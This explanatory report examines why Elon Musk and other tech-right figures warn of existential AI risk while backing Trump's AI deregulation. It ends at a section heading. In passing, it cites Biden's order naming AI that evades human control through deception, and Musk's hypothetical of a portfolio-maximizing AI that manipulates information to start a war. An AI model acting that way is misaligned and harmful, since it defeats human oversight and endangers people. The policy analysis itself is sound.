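# Tech-right figures who warn of existential AI risk while backing deregulation

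## The people in question and the four explanations for their record

Several technology founders and politicians on the American right have warned that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently escape human control. They have also backed Donald Trump, who revoked the main federal rules on the most advanced AI systems on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, is the most complete example. On August 26, 2024, he wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He called it "a tough call" and cited the risk to the public, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024).

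By then Musk had been supporting Trump for six weeks. He announced his endorsement shortly after a gunman wounded Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on July 13, according to the New Statesman (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also lists him among the backers of a new pro-Trump super PAC (a campaign fund that can raise unlimited sums). Republican delegates adopted their platform on July 15, according to the dates in Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. It promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (Fortune, 2024), a pledge Trump had already made at a rally in late 2023 (Defense One, 2024). So Musk asked one government to impose safety rules on AI developers while he was helping to elect a candidate who had promised to remove federal ones.

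In this report, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Most complaints about AI, including serious ones about fraud, lost jobs or biased software, concern much smaller harms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier rules are legal duties on the developers of these models, such as safety tests, reports to government or review before release.

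Preemption is federal action that blocks or overrides state laws. It became important because states took up rules for frontier AI when Congress did not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, told Bloomberg TV that he would have preferred a federal law but that Congress had a very poor record on regulating technology, Hetzner reported. Trump has since sought a single national policy through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). His officials have also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

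The tech right is the group of technology founders, investors and allied politicians who backed Trump from 2024 on. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) credits the name to the writer Richard Hanania. He used it in 2023 for a looser group, some of whom were then supporting Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. In *Understanding the Tech Right*, Hanania described them as believers in technology, markets and natural inequality who thought most supposed threats to humanity were overblown, though some thought the "AI doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, had a good argument.

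### What Biden's AI order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages, and its frontier rules take up only a small part of them. Those rules relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. They applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models, which were large, broadly trained models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first two were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. The third, "permitting the evasion of human control or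 oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", brought a version of the worry about losing control of AI into federal policy.

Companies that were building such models, or that showed an intent to, had to report to the government on an ongoing basis about:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they guarded them;
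- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and what the company had done about the results.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Hetzner estimated that training at the higher threshold would cost more than $100 million. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

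The reporting duty was fairly light. Developers needed no license to train or release a model, and the order did not set up government testing of models before release. Platformer says the order told companies to run safety tests and share the results before release, which somewhat overstates the text. Until federal testing guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any relevant red-team tests it "has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

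The rest of the order dealt with civil rights, workers, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Trump rescinded the whole order at once, which complicates the puzzle. Republicans objected in their platform to "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as to the burden on innovation, and a person could want the equity provisions gone without minding the reports on dangerous models. An advocate of beating China might even have wanted to keep the provision that required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

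### Who fits the description

Musk fits every part of the puzzle, since he has publicly warned that AI poses an existential risk, asked for rules on frontier AI, and backed Trump since 2024. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) traced his warnings and requests for regulation back to at least 2014. It described him as having "two very different personas", one that feared runaway superintelligence and another that campaigned against "woke" AI and was allied with people who regard safety measures as censorship.

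JD Vance, the vice president, is harder to place. He has close ties to the group. He worked at a venture firm that the investor Peter Thiel cofounded, and Thiel gave $15 million to his 2022 Senate campaign, according to The New York Review of Books, which adds that Thiel, Musk and the investor David Sacks all lobbied Trump to put him on the ticket. Vance has warned about AI repeatedly, but mostly about dangers other than extinction. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him on his discomfort with a mock burial for a retired AI model and with people taking marital advice from chatbots, and on the need for humans to make decisions over life and death. Rodriguez and Cox count him among the readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but that doesn't mean he accepts it. His best-known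 position on AI rules is his opposition to "excessive regulation". Because he holds office, his beliefs could change policy.

Thiel has moved furthest. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, he began funding Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005. Yudkowsky was one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on AI risk. Twenty years later Thiel told a private audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Thiel was an early supporter of Trump, but he did not ask for rules and then help to remove them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that he has argued against the regulatory state for some thirty years. His case shows how a person can fund work on a danger and later come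 to fear the politics of preventing it more than the danger itself.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Musk's chief rival, provides a comparison from outside the tech right. He has also warned that AI could end in disaster, and in May 2023 he proposed to the Senate a new agency to license the training of AI models. If Altman and Musk respond to particular rules in much the same way, owning a large AI company probably explains more of Musk's conduct than his politics do.

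Two of the best-known members of the tech right, Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, largely reject the extinction warning. Their opposition to regulation is consistent with that view, whether or not they are right about the danger. Platformer quotes Sacks, who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, on a "doomer industrial complex" that he believes spreads fear in order to shape regulation. Andreessen opposed SB 1047. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* reproduces his account of turning to Trump after hearing that Biden officials meant to pick two or three big technology firms and regulate them in the name of national security.

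Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, falls just outside this group. In *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he called for federal oversight to keep people safe and let the technology grow sustainably, but he did not warn of extinction. By August 2026 he was cautioning that excessive restrictions could drive investment out of the country.

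Only Musk clearly meets every criterion. Vance meets the political one and perhaps half of another. Claims about what "the tech right" thinks of existential risk are therefore based on very few people, and a good explanation of Musk's record may not apply to anyone else.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that Musk sincerely believes what he says about AI, and backed Trump for reasons that had little to do with it or that outweighed his concerns about it. A more cynical explanation is that warnings and calls for rules are strategic positioning to help a business or a political career. Axios raised this possibility about Musk in November 2024, suggesting that with xAI competing in the industry, his stance might become "less a matter of philosophy than of self-interest".

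A third explanation is that the danger is real but the government is the wrong body to deal with it. The usual reason given is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Gil, in *AI Regulation*, describes how this happens from an investor's perspective: officials hope for later jobs in the industry or respond to its lobbying, established firms learn to please them, and the rules come to favor those firms over newcomers. Sacks saw Altman's licensing proposal as regulatory capture, according to the All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023). Thiel goes well beyond this and fears that a worldwide safety regime would become a tyranny.

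The last explanation is the race argument, the claim that a careful developer or country lowers the risk by reaching advanced AI first. Someone who accepts it can think AI is extremely dangerous and still want fewer rules, if the rules slow the careful side more than the careless one.

| Explanation | Conduct it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Steady warnings, including when they are costly; support for rules that bind one's own firm; serious safety work at that firm; protest when allies remove safeguards | Silence at the removal of safeguards despite having influence; weak safety practice at one's own firm |
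| Strategic positioning | Support for rules that bind rivals and resistance to rules that bind oneself; warnings that rise and fall with one's market position | Support for a rule that costs one's own firm at least as much as its rivals |
| Distrust of regulators | Opposition to agencies with wide discretion, whichever party runs them; more tolerance for narrow duties such as disclosure or liability | Calls for a new regulator; comfort with the same powers once allies hold them |
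| Race argument | Support for faster building at home and for limits on the rival's access to chips; safety work good enough to justify the claim to be the careful side | Calls for one's own side to stop alone; help for the rival; no visible difference in care |

Some kinds of conduct distinguish the four explanations much better than others. A warning is easy to make and fits all four. Support for a rule that would bind one's own company is more informative. Musk backed SB 1047, which would probably have applied to xAI, as Hetzner pointed out at the time. His support counts against the crudest version of strategic positioning but doesn't rule the explanation out, because xAI was only a year old and a late entrant can gain from a law that slows the leaders more than it slows the entrant.

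The distrust explanation was tested when the administration itself turned back toward reviewing models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this voluntary arrangement as stopping short of licensing. Anyone who opposes such powers on principle should object to them under a friendly president too, and Sacks did. By August 2026 he had left the czar's post and was warning that a self-regulatory body for AI would be a "Trojan horse" for mandatory rules, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He is not among those who fear extinction, but those who do can be judged by whether they are as consistent.

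Several of the explanations can be true at once, and in practice they probably are. In October 2024 Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he did not trust OpenAI or Altman, and that the most powerful AI should not be in untrustworthy hands. Someone who sincerely feared AI might say this, as might someone making the race argument or running a competing company, and Musk fit at least two of these descriptions. Lichtenberg similarly concludes that Thiel appears to mean his theology seriously, and that it also condemns everyone who would regulate his investments. Sincerity and self-interest are hard to distinguish when they lead to the same position, so the informative episodes are those in which they conflict.

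The support for Trump may also have had little to do with AI. The experts in KQED's *Silicon Valley Elites Move Right, Embrace Trump* (2024) thought technology executives wanted less regulation, lower taxes and more government contracts. Hanania thought the motive was closer to partisan loyalty. He described a friend in biotechnology who would not accept that conservatives were the greater threat to his field and kept inventing scenarios in which liberals banned it. If Musk endorsed Trump for either reason, the endorsement is poor evidence of what he believed about AI. His responses to particular AI rules are better evidence, especially once he had influence with the president.

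## Musk's warnings and calls for regulation, 2014–2022

By October 2014, Musk was asking for government oversight of AI, fourteen months before he cofounded an AI laboratory and almost ten years before he endorsed Trump. He had less to gain from the subject then, so these early statements are a useful baseline for judging what he did later.

Musk's interest in AI risk seems to date from 2012. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a conversation at his rocket factory with Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to dispose of people. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided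 that Hassabis might be right, and he invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

### From warning to oversight, 2014–2015

On August 3, 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to his Twitter followers. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduced a second post, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so the danger he described was that something smarter would replace humans. He asked only for care and did not say who should take it.

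He went further that October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where an audience member asked what he thought of AI and whether he planned to enter the field. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk did not answer the second question but guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He compared its developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. This time he also called for "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level".

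In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Leading AI researchers had just signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk agreeing with them. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research center on existential risk that Musk advised. The institute chose 37 projects, with additional funding from the Open Philanthropy Project. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study on keeping AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research center. The gift was small for a billionaire, but it funded other people's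 research and gave him no product to sell.

Musk also met alone with President Barack Obama in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but he concluded that the issue would not rank high enough for Obama to act on it. Isaacson presents this failure as one reason Musk turned to building a laboratory instead.

### The quarrel with Larry Page and the founding of OpenAI

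The other reason was Google, whose cofounder Larry Page had been friends with Musk for more than a decade. Musk often stayed at Page's house and raised the dangers of AI late into the night. According to Isaacson, their disagreement came to a head at Musk's birthday party in 2013, where Musk argued that without safeguards, AI systems might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of bias toward his own species, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

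This account, including Page's reasoning, comes largely from Musk, who described the dispute to Isaacson, and it casts Musk as the defender of humanity. The date is also in doubt. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party, in July 2015. If that is right, Google had already bought DeepMind, and Musk and Sam Altman had already agreed on the outline of OpenAI, so the argument can't have caused Musk's opposition to the purchase or his decision to start OpenAI, though years of similar conversations could have. Fortune (2023) attributes the end of the friendship to Musk's hiring of Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, for OpenAI.

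Musk tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, looked for financing to block the deal, and he told DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Google's Larry Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk. It met once, and Musk dismissed it as worthless.

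In response, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would counter Google and share its work. Over dinner they had discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by large corporations would be safer than many independent ones. Isaacson writes that they decided in favor of many because competing systems would check one another. Musk therefore feared both a machine that escapes human control and one that obeys the wrong person. Openness mainly addresses the second danger, and it could make the first worse.

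A correspondent raised that objection with Musk within weeks, in an email that became public around his later lawsuit against OpenAI. The correspondent sent him an essay about the possibility that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computing power build an unsafe one. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such a system, and Musk answered "Yup". He had therefore accepted quite early that openness might have to end, even though it was OpenAI's main public argument.

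In June 2015, The Decoder reports, Altman proposed to Musk that they hold back a letter in favor of AI regulation until the new laboratory was under way, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman had a reasonable argument for waiting, since he expected more people to support the letter once the laboratory existed. But Musk was now willing, within weeks of asking Obama for regulation, to delay a public appeal for it until his own project had launched.

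Musk proposed announcing $1 billion in funding for OpenAI and said he would cover whatever other donors did not provide. But OpenAI, his opponent in the lawsuit, says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others.

### The 2017 proposal

Musk gave his fullest account of what he wanted at a National Governors Association meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, on July 15, 2017. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* identifies the questioner as Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, who asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said robots would do everything better than people, but he spent more of his answer on what he called "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

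One of Musk's two arguments for regulating early was about timing. Normally, he said, many bad things happen, the public protests, and years later a government sets up an agency over the industry's opposition. Society can survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs or food, because the failures harm some people and not civilization as a whole. He thought a government that waited for an AI disaster would act too late.

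The second argument was about competition. A company that declines to build AI will be crushed by rivals that race ahead, so even companies that would prefer to be careful build it. Shareholders add to the pressure. Only an outside authority can slow everyone at once, so Musk wanted regulators to tell "all the teams in the game" to pause and make sure their work was safe. This standard case for regulation also explains how a person might keep building AI while asking the government to restrain everyone who builds it.

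Governors wanted to know what this would mean in practice. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, asked how leaders should approach the subject, and Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican, asked what rules Musk had in mind "beyond slow down". From his replies, in the full transcript that The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* provides, the proposal had roughly these steps:

1. The government creates an ordinary regulatory agency. Its initial task is to gain "insight", meaning an accurate understanding of what AI developers are doing and how fast the technology is moving.
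2. Once the agency understands the situation, it writes rules to protect public safety.
3. Developers go ahead when the regulators are convinced that it is safe, and otherwise slow down.

Musk's model for regulating AI was the Federal Aviation Administration. He said even extreme libertarians would not want to abolish it and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a quarter when profits were down. He also cited the Food and Drug Administration and the federal agency for car safety in a later interview, apparently from 2019, excerpted in the clip *Elon Musk: Regulation of AI Safety*.

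Aviation is an imperfect model for AI regulation because its regulators judge new aircraft partly by what they have learned from decades of crashes. Musk said that learning from disasters would be too dangerous with AI, so his agency would have needed another way to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. He did not suggest any, though the insight stage was probably the closest he came to an answer.

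Musk was generally unenthusiastic about regulation but made an exception for AI. Earlier in the same session, he told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and mentioned old state laws that required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of an automobile.

Less than three weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call, he made a more modest request. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him distinguishing insight from oversight. He said the government should "at least" understand what was going on and then decide which rules were appropriate. He denied wanting to stop AI development. The insight stage alone is close to the reporting duty in Biden's later order. The pause until regulators were satisfied went well beyond that order.

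### Objections from governors and researchers

Hickenlooper was receptive. He told NPR that he had thought more about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend, according to KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He also argued for moving early on political grounds, because once an industry is established, every rule takes something away from somebody who already has it.

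Ducey, who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, was not persuaded. He was surprised that Musk wanted them "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", and argued that people who heard natural gas described only as colorless, odorless and explosive would ban it. Musk answered that the agency would begin by learning. He said AI companies, "most of them, not mine", would complain that rules stifle innovation and drive the industry to China, but he thought this was false, since Boeing had not moved to China to escape aviation rules.

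That reply addresses companies relocating, but not the separate worry that Chinese developers might get ahead while American ones waited for approval. The futurist Martin Ford raised that worry days later in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017). Ford considered Musk's fears legitimate, but thought that what Musk feared was probably at least 30 to 50 years away and that the United States could not afford to fall behind in the meantime.

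Several AI researchers disputed Musk's warnings. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales called him alarmist. Walsh had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. He still wanted governments to start regulating AI immediately, beginning with biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the abuse of personal data. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to both Musk's warning and his call for regulation. He regarded extinction as a distraction from concerns about jobs and weapons, and said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, argued that people who imagine machines taking over are projecting, because a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence.

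LeCun's objection is the deepest of these, but it addresses only part of Musk's case. At the same meeting, Musk had described a system told only to maximize the value of a stock portfolio. It might buy defense stocks, bet against consumer stocks and start a war by manipulating information. Such a system would cause harm by pursuing a narrow goal without regard for people, not out of any wish to dominate them. The objection about timing was a stronger response to Musk's urgency. If advanced AI was fifty years away, a government could wait for decades and still regulate in advance. Musk never gave the governors a date, and based his urgency on how fast the field was moving.

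When Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, criticized Musk's warnings that summer, Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject "limited".

### From alarm to resignation, 2018–2022

At the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2018, Musk said self-described AI experts who were not worried about AI were "fools". He said they disliked the idea that a machine could be smarter than them. According to MedCity News' *Elon Musk: AI is far more dangerous than nukes*, his evidence came mainly from the board game Go. He said DeepMind's program AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat a reasonably good player to beating the world's best in six to nine months, and its successor had learned from the rules alone by playing against itself. He again called for a public body with "insight and then oversight", though he said he would normally want to minimize regulation.

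AI had improved at Go fast enough to surprise experts, but Musk's extrapolations from such progress were less reliable. In the same session he predicted that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle essentially all kinds of driving and be at least 100 to 200 percent safer than a person, which did not happen. A listener could reasonably have taken his warning seriously while discounting his timeline.

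Musk's relationship with OpenAI broke down that year. According to Isaacson, he had wanted to merge it into Tesla, and the OpenAI team refused. In September he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened, and he had become more fatalistic. But he again asked for a government agency in the interview that appears to date from 2019, and in February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that governments should regulate every organization developing advanced AI, including Tesla.

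The 2019 interview also bears on the theory that Musk distrusts regulators. He raised regulatory capture himself, citing the tobacco industry and the carmakers who fought seat belts for a decade or more. He concluded that companies delay rules that would save lives, so an AI agency should exist before they can do so. Someone who mainly feared regulators would have drawn the opposite lesson. If distrust of AI agencies explains his conduct after 2024, he must have acquired it later or distrusted particular officials more than the idea of an agency.

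### How much the early record proves

Sincere belief best explains Musk's conduct in this period. His warnings were consistent, he paid for safety research, and he asked for rules before he had a competing laboratory. Strategic positioning is a poor explanation for his 2014 statements but a more plausible one for those of 2017. By then he was funding OpenAI, which trailed DeepMind, and a regulator with the power to pause every team would have held back the leader. In emails from February 2016, he had written that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. OpenAI says that two months after the governors' meeting he created a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) as a proposed new structure for the laboratory.

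The larger weakness is that Musk's calls for AI regulation were so unspecific. In these years he did not propose a bill, a threshold for which systems the rules would cover, or a test developers would have to pass. He could discuss narrower regulations when his business depended on them. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that direct sales of cars by manufacturers, which mattered greatly to Tesla, came up in his private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut at the same conference. His calls for AI regulation show what he feared and what kind of institution he wanted, but they never committed him to a specific rule that might go against his interests.

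At the governors' session in Providence, Musk also discussed his work with Trump. He had joined one of the president's advisory councils early in 2017 and resigned when Trump decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. He told the audience that it had been worth trying, and that he had used the meetings to argue for sustainability and less harsh immigration laws. He did not mention raising AI, but his resignation showed that he had been willing to publicly give up access to a president over a policy he considered important.

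In his August 2024 post supporting SB 1047, Musk claimed that he had advocated AI regulation "for over 20 years", as Hetzner reported. The earliest clear example here is his MIT answer, which came just under ten years before the post. Even then, he said only that he was "increasingly inclined to think" some oversight was necessary, which sounds as if he was still making up his mind. Isaacson's account makes the 20-year claim even less likely, because it says Hassabis persuaded Musk to add AI to his list of threats in 2012. An earlier statement may exist, but the evidence supports only about ten years.

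## 2023: the pause letter, a new AI company and the call for a referee

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. He had been calling for regulation for more than eight years without backing a particular rule, but the letter set a threshold, a minimum length for the pause and a fallback if the companies refused. He had incorporated a new AI company thirteen days before the date on the letter, and critics soon accused him of trying to hold his rivals back while he caught up.

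### The terms of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, dated the letter March 22, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

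During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted longer-lasting measures, including regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm, and tracking of highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. The signatories, several of whom were tech leaders themselves, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

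The proposed pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue, and that the pause would affect "a very small pool" of developers. Verification was the weakest part of the proposal. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and the signatories did not explain how an outsider would check that a laboratory had stopped. Tracking large computing clusters might eventually have made such checks possible. Seven months after the letter, Biden's AI order required owners to report these clusters.

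Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became news on March 29, and by September there were over 33,000, according to Fortune (2023). The signatories included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI built image generators. Pranksters added some false names after the letter leaked early. Musk's signature was genuine, but he does not seem to have helped write the letter. The institute's staff drafted it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign.

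Musk appears to be the only prominent signatory who later became a well-known Trump backer. Most of the signatories the institute featured in May 2023 were academics, many of them outside the United States. The other technology founders among them, such as Wozniak, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Chris Larsen of Ripple, did not join the tech right. Some of the thousands of lesser-known signatories probably did support Trump, but the list suggests little overlap between people who wanted to halt frontier training and people who wanted Trump back in office.

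Some of those who rejected the pause were just as worried as Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google that spring to warn about it, thought a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed that it was a collective action problem, in which no developer wants to stop unless the others do. The institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a reasonable defense of a six-month pause, but a much weaker defense of a moratorium that continued until the new safety protocols were ready.

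### The founding of xAI

Musk's new company took shape over the same months:

- On February 17, Musk complained that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", as Fortune (2023) reported.
- On February 27, The Information reported that he had been talking to AI researchers about a laboratory to rival ChatGPT. He had reportedly chosen Igor Babuschkin to lead it, according to Fortune (2023).
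- On March 9, he registered X.AI in Nevada, with himself as sole director. The company authorized the sale of 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.
- On March 29, news organizations reported the pause letter.
- On April 11, Insider reported that Twitter, which Musk owned, had bought 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train large models.
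- On April 14, the Nevada filing came to light, as IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported.
- On April 17, Fox News broadcast an interview with Tucker Carlson in which Musk announced a planned chatbot called TruthGPT. He had recorded it four days earlier, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023).
- On July 12, he launched the company publicly as xAI.
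- In early November, xAI released its first model, Grok.

The incorporation is the strongest evidence among the spring entries and the most damaging to Musk, because he already had a company when the letter appeared and the public learned of it only afterward. The processor purchase is weaker evidence. Data Center Dynamics noted that the reports did not make clear whether Musk or Twitter had bought the processors, and Twitter might have wanted them for its own products. But the order was large. Business Insider's *Elon Musk's AI ambitions for Twitter* (2023) pointed out that Microsoft had used the same number in the supercomputer it built for OpenAI in 2020.

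Musk gave Carlson a safety argument for starting the company. He wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and suggested in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* that a system that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, "because we are an interesting part of the universe". The argument is weak because people cage, dissect and use up many things that interest them, and a curious machine might find some other use of the planet more interesting than its inhabitants.

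Musk also complained to Carlson that developers were training AI to be "politically correct", which he considered another way of saying untruthful. He had written in December 2022 that training AI to be "woke" was "deadly". Carlson worried less that AI might enslave people than that it would control their understanding of reality. Musk kept returning to the larger danger, saying AI had the potential for "civilizational destruction", with a probability that might be small but was not trivial. From this point on, he used the language of safety for two separate problems, AI that kills people and AI with the wrong politics, and a regulator could solve either one without solving the other.

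### Was the letter a tactic?

Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn cofounder who had helped Musk start OpenAI, told CNBC in early April that some of the support for a pause amounted to "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up", as Business Insider reported. He called Musk's participation a strategic move. After the report about the processors, Business Insider concluded that Hoffman was right and Musk's plea was at least partly a business maneuver against OpenAI.

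Hoffman had a conflict of interest too. He had cofounded Inflection AI, another developer of large models, and his argument against a slowdown favored his own company. He said it would make AI less safe because larger models were easier to align with human interests. But this doesn't mean he was wrong about Musk's conflict of interest.

Business Insider's article exaggerated in claiming that Musk was doing "the very opposite" of what he had asked for. The pause covered only training beyond GPT-4, and Musk had no model. These same facts give the accusation its force, because a ceiling at GPT-4's level would have blocked the leader's next step while leaving a newcomer free to hire researchers, buy chips and train its first models. Musk could have kept to every term of the letter and still gained on OpenAI. He was also adding another competitor to what the signatories called an "out-of-control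 race".

A six-month pause might have let Musk's company, xAI, close up to six months of its gap with OpenAI. If the pause had begun at the end of March, it would have ended in late September, over a month before xAI released Grok, so the letter's limit at GPT-4's level would not have held xAI back. The gain would probably have been less than six months, since OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, doing research and preparing its next training run. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a pause of exactly six months might have delayed it very little. A longer moratorium would have delayed OpenAI more, but xAI would eventually have reached the same limit.

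Musk's defenders can also point out that his warnings began before he had any AI laboratory, which shows that he did not invent the danger to hurt OpenAI. The early warnings are good evidence of what he feared, but much weaker evidence of why he signed the pause letter in 2023, when his fears and his business interests favored the same policy.

Musk replied that he had never expected the letter to work. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said at the VivaTech conference in France on June 16, according to Mollman, adding that he had wanted to state his view for the record. In November, after xAI released Grok and users mocked him for having signed, he wrote that he had known the letter was "futile" and wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", Benzinga reported.

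If this is true, he can't have been counting on a head start. Pichai had similarly guessed in March that the letter was probably meant as a "conversation starter". However, Musk made both remarks after the pause had failed to happen, and they weaken the case for his sincerity as well as the case against it. Someone who signs a proposal he believes is hopeless gives up almost nothing. Musk could have given up more by disclosing his company when he signed, or by promising that it would stay below GPT-4's level until the safety protocols existed. He does not seem to have done either.

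The letter looks like a poor tactic for catching up with OpenAI, and Musk's long record of warnings makes a purely commercial motive unlikely. It is harder to dismiss the weaker accusation that he found it easy to recommend a pause that would have restricted other companies before his own.

### The extinction statement he did not sign

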